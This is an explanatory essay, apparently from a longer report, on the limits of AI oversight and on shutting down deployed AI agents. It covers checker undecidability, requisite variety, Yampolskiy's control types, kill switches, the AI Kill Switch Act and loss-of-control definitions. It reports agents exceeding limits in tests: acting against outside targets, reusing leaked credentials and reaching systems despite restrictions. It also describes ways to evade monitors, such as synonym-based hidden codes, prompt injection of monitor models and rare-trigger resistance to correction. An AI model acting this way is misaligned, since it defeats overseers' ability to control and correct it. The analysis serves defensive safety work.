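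CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions because they expect people to want help with problems like epidemics and climate change, which they think are too broad for a restricted machine. Later developments somewhat support their view, since AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. Designers who allow this have to restrict what those programs can do.

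### Checkers that reject what they cannot judge

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must keep them from ever performing a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation by running the program and watching it, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. One example program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The gatekeeper's task is much easier if it is allowed to reject some safe programs.

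A cautious gatekeeper rejects the Goldbach program. The eBPF verifier, for example, lets small programs run in the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from operations with proven properties and requiring that the systems always finish running. Developers do not build today's language models this way.

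A cautious gatekeeper also rejects useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small machines, using the crude rule that a machine may not contain the forbidden action at all. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

A time limit also makes the problem solvable. If a program may run for at most a million steps, the gatekeeper can run it for a million steps in isolation and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can do much better in the worst case. A program can run the gatekeeper's procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, as in Turing's proof, so any verdict that arrives before the time is up is wrong. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states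 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

How common such programs are depends on who writes them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. CSER similarly remarks that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. An intruder or a machine working against its operator would make that effort.

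*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there is some truth it cannot verify, even if inputs have a limited length. The proof allows this truth to differ between checkers, so a second checker may cover a gap in the first. But an opponent who knows which checkers the operator uses can look for a gap common to all of them.

Cautious checkers work better against such opponents, because a valid proof of safety is valid whoever wrote the program. The opponent has to corrupt the checker or find a harmful action that the rules do not forbid. The second is probably easier, because the harm an action does can depend on the state of the plant. Closing a valve, for example, may be harmless or disastrous, whereas Pérez-Acle's forbidden action is a single specified operation.

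An attacker may also alter an AI system after it has passed the check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might produce, whether it will ever resist correction. The paper also claims that a fast randomised check can decide whether the chance of resistance within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. This claim looks too strong, because an agent could draw a random 100-digit number and resist correction only if the number solves a puzzle written into its program. The chance of resistance is then zero only if the puzzle has no solution, and no known method can quickly determine whether it has one for every puzzle. Test runs can show that resistance is rare, but they would almost certainly miss a case like this, just as ordinary tests miss a backdoor.

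### Too few responses

Overseers who could predict an AI's behaviour might still lack enough ways to respond to it. This argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose the level in a tank rises each hour by a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 8. The operator sees the rise and can either do nothing or drain 4 centimetres. Her best rule is to drain only after a rise of 5 or more. The level then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 centimetres higher, so two responses reduce eight possible disturbances to four outcomes.

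No rule can leave fewer than four different levels, because with two responses for eight disturbances she must use one response for at least four of them, and the same response to different rises leaves different levels. She could keep the level constant only if she could drain eight different amounts. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby related this law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove.

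Applied to AI, the argument is that an advanced AI can do an enormous number of different things, while its overseers have few responses, such as approving an action, refusing it or stopping the system. By Ashby's law, many outcomes that the overseers did not choose must therefore remain possible.

That much follows if the law applies, but the AI may still be under control, because the remaining outcomes may all be acceptable. If the tank has room for another 4 centimetres each hour, the operator's two responses are enough. She could also reduce the number of disturbances by fitting a narrower inlet pipe that never lets the level rise by more than 4 centimetres. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such passive protection by subtracting a buffering term from the variety the controller must handle.

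Limited permissions do the same for an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends them, along with independent authorisation, to keep important activity within limits that people can assess without reviewing every action. Reviewers still need usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome.

Ashby's law also assumes that no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. A drain that empties a tank breaks this condition, because the tank ends up empty whatever its level was before. A working off switch does much the same to an AI system. The law therefore gives a good reason to doubt that people can steer a superintelligence in detail with a few simple orders, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could stop it.

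An intruder who falsifies the reading can leave the operator worse off than if she had no control. He can get her to drain 4 centimetres after a rise of 1 and to do nothing after a rise of 8. The level can then end up anywhere from 3 centimetres lower to 8 centimetres higher, a range of twelve possible outcomes, compared with eight if she never used the drain. An AI system that determines what its overseers see has the same power.

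*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that a monitor that reads one output at a time and sorts it into categories cannot detect a hidden code that leaves the frequency of each category unchanged. For example, if the monitor only rates messages as harmful or harmless, an AI could pass information to another AI through its choice of synonyms. The paper proposes using finer categories or adding a channel that the AI does not control. The added channel is more useful against a compromised machine, because finer categories don't help if the machine can falsify what the monitor reads.

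### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest claim. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that humanity can't stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He argues from the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

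He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!":

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

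In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version, Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control provides both complete control and complete safety. Explicit control is unsafe, as the car on the highway shows. It is also incomplete, because a machine cannot obey the order "Disobey!" without also disobeying it. Under delegated control the machine makes the decisions, so people have no control, and they are not safe either if its values differ from theirs. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

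The paradox proves that no machine can obey every order that can be put into words, but this is a very small gap in control. Device 7 cannot receive the order "Disobey!", and a machine that can receive it could reply that it cannot comply. Nobody would call a valve uncontrollable because it can't be open and closed at the same time. ISO/IEC's specification avoids the problem by counting only failures to carry out feasible instructions.

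Yampolskiy's claims about the other three kinds of control are arguments rather than proofs. He assumes, for example, that any difference in values leaves people neither in control nor safe. But patients rely on doctors whose values differ somewhat from their own. Patients can change doctors, however, and a superintelligence might not allow itself to be replaced. He also treats implicit and aligned control only briefly, as compromises between the extremes. The off-switch game shows that a machine can have its own reason to defer to people, at least under the game's assumptions.

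Malicious orders are a harder problem for Yampolskiy's critics. He argues that an AI that obeys malicious people is unsafe, but that if it is protected from their control, everyone else loses control of it too. Authentication stops strangers from giving orders, but not a malicious operator or someone who has stolen the operator's key.

Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that no safe design can keep all advanced AI under control, because someone could copy a safe system, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version too widely for anyone to recall it. This shows that a safe design cannot protect people from altered copies. Whether anyone could obtain such a copy and the computers to run it depends on security and law, which the proof does not cover.

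### Perfect and adequate control

Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from control theory, cybernetics and other fields. He argues that solving the control problem would mean several of them are wrong. That would follow if controlling an AI required doing what those results rule out, but he mostly shows only that the problems are similar. For example, control theorists have proved that some systems cannot reach every state, but Kalman's test identifies the systems that can.

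Another borrowed result is Ashby's argument that a regulator acting only on its own errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would have nothing to act on. A thermostat, for example, never holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, but it can usually keep the temperature close enough for comfort.

The best reply to Yampolskiy is therefore that control may be adequate in the cases that matter even if it cannot be perfect in every case. Thorstad similarly states the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may differ between them. Yampolskiy accepts that people could give up some capability in return for control and have a very beneficial system that poses only a limited risk, but he denies that this is enough when human survival is at stake.

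He has a point, since small risks add up. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year amounts to a 63% risk over a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2%. Adequate long-term control therefore requires the risk to keep falling, even as machines and attackers become more capable. None of the three arguments shows that this is impossible, but the replies to them don't show that it can be done.

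Alfonseca and colleagues also don't rule out imperfect control. They accept that approximate checkers might reduce the chance of error as far as people like, though never to zero, and note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a disaster. But they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

Researchers have begun to look for guarantees that tolerate some error. *Core Safety Values* gives one for its agent, which ranks waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible actions above its task. Even if the agent has learned these goals imperfectly, the chance that it violates them in a single round stays below a limit proportional to the size of the errors.

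The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. It can apply only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before, so it covers only extremely short-sighted agents. For errors of a given size, the upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. After ten rounds it is over 400 million times the limit for one round, so the limit is useful only if the errors are extremely small. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has rewritten the agent's goals. For agents that an attacker may have altered, the paper recommends statistical checks over limited periods, combined with layers of detection and response.

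## Shutting down deployed AI systems

Biyani and colleagues tested stop requests on one agent and one recorded task at a time. A company that halts a deployed AI service has more to stop, and some of it may be running on other companies' computers.

### What has to stop

A language model does nothing unless a computer runs it, a process called inference. If the operator's servers stop inference, the model can't take any new actions, but tasks it has already started may continue without it. For example, it may have scheduled an email, set a program to run every night, or asked an agent running on another company's model to book a delivery.

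The agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital passes that other services accept, can also keep working after it is shut down. Many passes are digitally signed and have an expiry time, and services accept them without checking with the issuer. A one-hour pass may therefore work until the hour is up even if the issuer cancels it, and anyone with a copy can use it in the meantime. A mild case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One agent left account credentials behind, and agents in later test runs found and used them, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Stopping the first agent after it had left the credentials would not have prevented their reuse.

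An operator's stop order reaches only the copies of a model on machines they control. The same weights may also be running for other customers, in another data centre, or on the computers of people who downloaded them.

### A payment that has already left

Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices. At 10:00 it reads a forged invoice and tells the bank to send €48,000 to a thief's account by instant payment. A clerk notices at 10:02 and presses stop, and the agent stops at once. Stopping the agent does not cancel the payment, because the bank acts on the instruction it has received even if the sender has since been shut down. Under EU rules, a payer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, and an instant payment in euros should arrive within ten seconds, so the thief should already have the money when the clerk presses stop.

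The clerk can ask for the money back, but that is a new request to another bank, which may find the account empty. Other payments the agent was handling that morning are easier to stop:

| Where the payment is at 10:02 | Does stopping the model stop it? | What else the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the invoice but sent nothing | Yes | Nothing more is needed |
| In the company's own queue, due to leave at 10:15 | No | Hold the queue |
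| At the bank, dated next week | No | Cancel it at the bank before the deadline |
| In the thief's account | No | Ask for the money back |

The clerk also has to do these things in the right order. If she first cancels every credential the company uses at the bank, she blocks new payments but may lock herself out of the page where she could cancel those scheduled for next week. The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own credential, which she can cancel while keeping hers.

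Restarting the agent can cause a second loss. If the agent was stopped after sending a payment instruction but before receiving the bank's reply, its records show no payment, and it may pay again. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank rejects the second copy.

A company that wants its stop button to work on payments has to delay them long enough for someone to press it. Holding every payment to a new account for an hour, for example, would have saved the €48,000 when a faster button would not, though some honest suppliers would have had to wait.

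### How fast a stop takes effect

The most precise public figure comes from OpenAI, whose *Control Room* describes a central system for its research computers that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Each job receives an identification number when it starts and sends this number with every request for output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and refuses the job's requests after a stop order.

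The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The engine presumably reuses recent answers for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can continue on a permission that has ended. A job with 200 agents, each acting once every five seconds, could take 1,400 more actions in that time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs, which could easily break a stop built into that code. The order applies to every model and engine the job uses, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, so it also covers delegated agents if they run under the same number. But the job's own program may keep running without model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Presumably that includes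 any script the model had already written and started.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has other tools for taking down the models that customers use. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs or had false alerts. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own upper limit for one kind of job.

Delays can also occur before anyone issues a stop command. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI reached an external chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Control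 Room would have made the manual shutdown quicker but helped less with the staff's uncertainty.

OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If they used the full time at each step, the job would stop after an hour and 35 seconds, with the switch itself taking only the 35 seconds, or 1% of the total. The rule is still a good one because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure, although that default was evidently not followed in September.

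In a similar incident at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Business Standard reports 122 runs on seven models between 25 and 28 July, with actions against outside targets in ten of the runs. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and it contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The team declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environment, according to Pinsent Masons.

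An hour is quick when people first have to work out what is happening. But the tests had begun three days earlier, so some of the actions may have been days old by then, and containing the incident could not undo messages that agents had already sent to real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it could resume most of its testing, after adding tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring of runs. Making it safe to restart took about nine weeks, far longer than containing the incident. A test laboratory can tolerate that delay, but few customers of a deployed service could.

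### Degrees of lost control

Responders also need to know how serious an incident is, but published definitions of loss of control use different criteria. MITRE's definition for industrial plants depends on whether operators still can't give commands after the interference ends. Definitions for AI depend on harm, oversight, or limits the system has crossed.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, sorts incidents by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. The researchers drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and arrived at three grades. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.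 Apollo Research calls the grades approximate and intends them as a vocabulary for policymakers.

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The study found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

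Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reserve the term for a system that has diverged so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. To give notice before that point, they propose seven indicators, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and five warning levels above normal operation:

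- Level 1: the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators coincide in one case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
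- Level 5: control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, and corrective measures don't work.

The lowest bar is in the STPA study of December 2025. For Barrett and colleagues, control has been lost when a system that someone is supposed to keep within certain safety constraints is operating outside them. An incident can therefore count before it has hurt anyone. The incident at AISI shows how far apart these definitions are:

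| Definition | AISI's tests in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A deviation, since the harm was limited and an hour was enough to contain it |
| Somani and colleagues | Arguable: oversight failed for a time, but the known consequences were small |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Not loss of control. Level 1 if a test on the live internet is a controlled test, otherwise at least Level 2 |
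| Barrett and colleagues | Loss of control, if leaving outsiders alone was one of the safety constraints |

According to Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. People may have taken such limits for granted without writing them down.

Responders can measure only some of this during an incident. A breached constraint is the easiest to detect, provided that someone has stated the constraint precisely ("no payment to an account that a person has not approved") and that the agent cannot access the logs. Responders can also check whether output continues after a stop order and whether other services still accept the agent's credentials. These checks are directly relevant to IST's Level 5, since trying a corrective measure is one way to find out whether it works.

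Apollo Research's grades are much harder to apply in time. Nobody knows in the first hour how much damage an incident will do, and people can confidently judge an incident "difficult but not impossible to contain" only after containing it. Intentions are also hard to judge, because an agent that leaves something out of its report may be concealing it or may have made a mistake, and the log can look the same in both cases. A breached constraint and an unanswered stop order therefore seem much more useful than a grade for deciding whether to stop a system. The grades are better suited to deciding afterwards how much regulation a class of incidents deserves.

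None of these measurements would detect what Barrett and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, call passive loss of control, in which no system resists orders but people stop exercising meaningful oversight. People would not be watching closely enough to press a stop button, even though it would still work.

### Who may order a stop

At present the developer usually decides whether to shut down a deployed system. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a policy. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier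 AI risk* (2026), an internal safety group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

The people who first see a problem are often engineers without the authority to stop an expensive job. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national AI project, would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause, and would give a board of experts legal power over major decisions. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan in which a company decides in advance which events trigger a response and who does what when one occurs. Such a plan might have reduced the confusion among OpenAI's staff in September.

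Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, but probably not an agent that pays invoices. The requirement is more demanding than cutting off the model's output, because somebody has to work out in advance what a safe state is. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for most uses by up to 16 months.

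Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the Commission to request that the maker of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a maker that does not comply. This power lets a regulator take a product off the market, and was not designed to stop an incident within minutes.

The United States has no comparable federal power, but a bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran unveiled it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September the bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

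The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeys could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that receives an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

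The bill's definition of a covered incident includes a system pursuing, outside tests, a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this covers an email assistant that has followed an instruction hidden in a newsletter, and only the requirement that action be proportionate would keep the response small. The definition also includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, apparently whether by the AI or by a human intruder. But it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the bill might not have applied to OpenAI's incident or AISI's, which both began in tests. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking strangers has left that environment, though Congress could settle the point by adding one sentence to the bill.

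### For and against a public switch

The main argument for giving a government this power is that stopping costs the developer money, while much of the harm from not stopping falls on other people. Help Net Security reports that tighter security had already caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. OpenAI nevertheless paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, and paused again in September, so companies do stop voluntarily. It is less certain that a company would do so in the week before a major product launch, with a rival close behind. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, Moran says more generally that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build.

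A legal duty to maintain a working way to shut down AI systems may be more valuable than the power to order a shutdown. Building Control Room required connecting every research job to a single checkpoint, which nobody can do in the middle of an emergency. The duty would also help a company that wants to shut down its own system and would otherwise find that it can't.

The objection that there is no single off switch applies much less to a model that only its developer runs, because all its output passes through inference engines that the developer controls. It does apply to the internet as a whole and to an agent's actions in other companies' systems. The objection is therefore stronger the more a model has already done outside its developer's systems. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

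Open-weight models are a more serious gap. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to that developer stops only its own service. Someone running a downloaded copy on rented computers would not fall under the American bill unless they also met its revenue threshold. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify and use such models with little oversight. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies release their weights when updating its definitions, but changing the definitions would not remove copies already downloaded. A government could instead order the companies that rent out computers to cut off particular customers, but this would take many orders and a slow search for the right machines.

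The most practical objection to a shutdown may be the harm to those who depend on the service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about business continuity. If a hospital's booking system, a bank's fraud checks and a grid company's assistant all use one model, a stop ordered because of a fourth customer would disable all three. The bill addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider milder measures, including slowing the model's output, disabling one capability, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

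Reverting to an earlier version of a model may not be safer. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1, hijacking attempts succeeded only when a filter had passed the request to an older model. Customers who need uninterrupted service would do better to choose a fallback in advance and test it, as utilities can test their manual controls.

Governments may also dispute who has the authority to order a shutdown. American officials could order one that cuts off European hospitals, and European officials might want to withdraw a model that the American government uses. One workable rule would let any competent authority order a short pause but require several to agree on a long one. This would limit the damage that one mistaken or politically motivated official could do, but disagreement among the authorities could prevent a long pause.

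### Checking the order

The American bill sets out who may order a shutdown and what happens to a company that ignores the order, but not how the company can tell that an order is genuine. An impostor could exploit this, because the threat of a $20 million daily penalty gives staff a reason to obey before checking, especially if the caller knows the right names and sounds impatient. A company and a government could prepare by exchanging public keys, agreeing on a number to call back, and practising. IST's researchers ran two tabletop exercises on loss of control and found a real gap in people's knowledge of what it might involve, so practice would probably reveal problems beyond missing contact details.

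The more an order would shut down, the more proof it should require. The threshold rule for doubtful orders compares the harm from obeying a false order with the harm from missing a genuine one. Stopping one research job by mistake wastes some computing time, so it makes sense to let any employee do it, just as railways let anyone signal a train to stop. Shutting down a service with a billion users is more like closing the whole railway, so the company could require two or three people to sign the order with separate keys. It could also slow the service when the first order arrives and stop it fully once the callback succeeds, which would limit the harm from waiting for proof.

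Permission to restart needs stronger protection than permission to stop, because an intruder who can make the inference engine treat a stopped job as still authorised can keep a dangerous job running, whereas one who can only send stop orders can cause an outage. If stopping and restarting required separate keys, held by different people, an intruder would at least have to steal both keys to gain both powers.

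If OpenAI's shutdown system, Control Room, fails or an attacker interferes with it, the company's engines refuse all requests until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Some attackers would be satisfied with that outage. In November this arrangement already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. It is the right choice for research, since an idle experiment does little harm. But if it protected a hospital's service, disabling one checkpoint would shut down the hospital's AI. The designers would need several independent checkpoints, or a limited mode in which the service can answer questions but can't act.

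A program may also order a shutdown. Diario TI describes the monitor on OpenAI's training runs as another model, which reads everything the model in training does and can send the stop command itself. This is faster than waiting for a person. But a monitor that reads an agent's text is exposed to prompt injection, which could cause it to miss a problem. An attacker could also use hidden text to trigger false alarms until staff start to ignore them. A few fixed rules that don't depend on any model's judgement, such as a limit on outgoing data, would be a useful second trigger.

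### Checking the result

A record that someone sent a stop order is weak evidence that anything stopped, as the valve at Three Mile Island showed. The American bill would therefore require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order and to preserve the model's weights and activity records. CISA would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry (automatic reports from the machines), on-site inspection or other forensic review.

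Some methods on that list are more independent than others. Telemetry usually comes from the company's own software, so an intruder or an AI system that had taken over that software could falsify it. An inspector could check on site which machines are running, but would need hours to get there. The bill sets no deadline for the check, so the government might have to rely on the company's word for days.

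Outside measurements such as electricity use are harder to fake, but they can miss a stop that affects one model among many. When OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments in August 2026, the share of its processors working on them fell by 59.2% in a week. More work on other models offset about 85% of that decline, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. A meter on the building would have shown almost no change despite the severe restrictions on Astra. Total power could also fall because of an unrelated fault while the model that was supposed to stop kept running.

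The outside services an agent acts on can often provide better evidence that it has stopped. For the payment agent, the bank's own list shows which payments have gone out, which are waiting and whether new ones are still arriving. The agent can't alter that list, and the list doesn't depend on the company's logs. The clerk could also ask the bank to check that the agent's cancelled credential no longer works. An operator with thousands of customers can't call every bank, but could arrange in advance for a sample of outside services to report any action under a cancelled credential. An action reported an hour after the stop would then reveal a forgotten queue, a delegated agent or a copy still running somewhere else.
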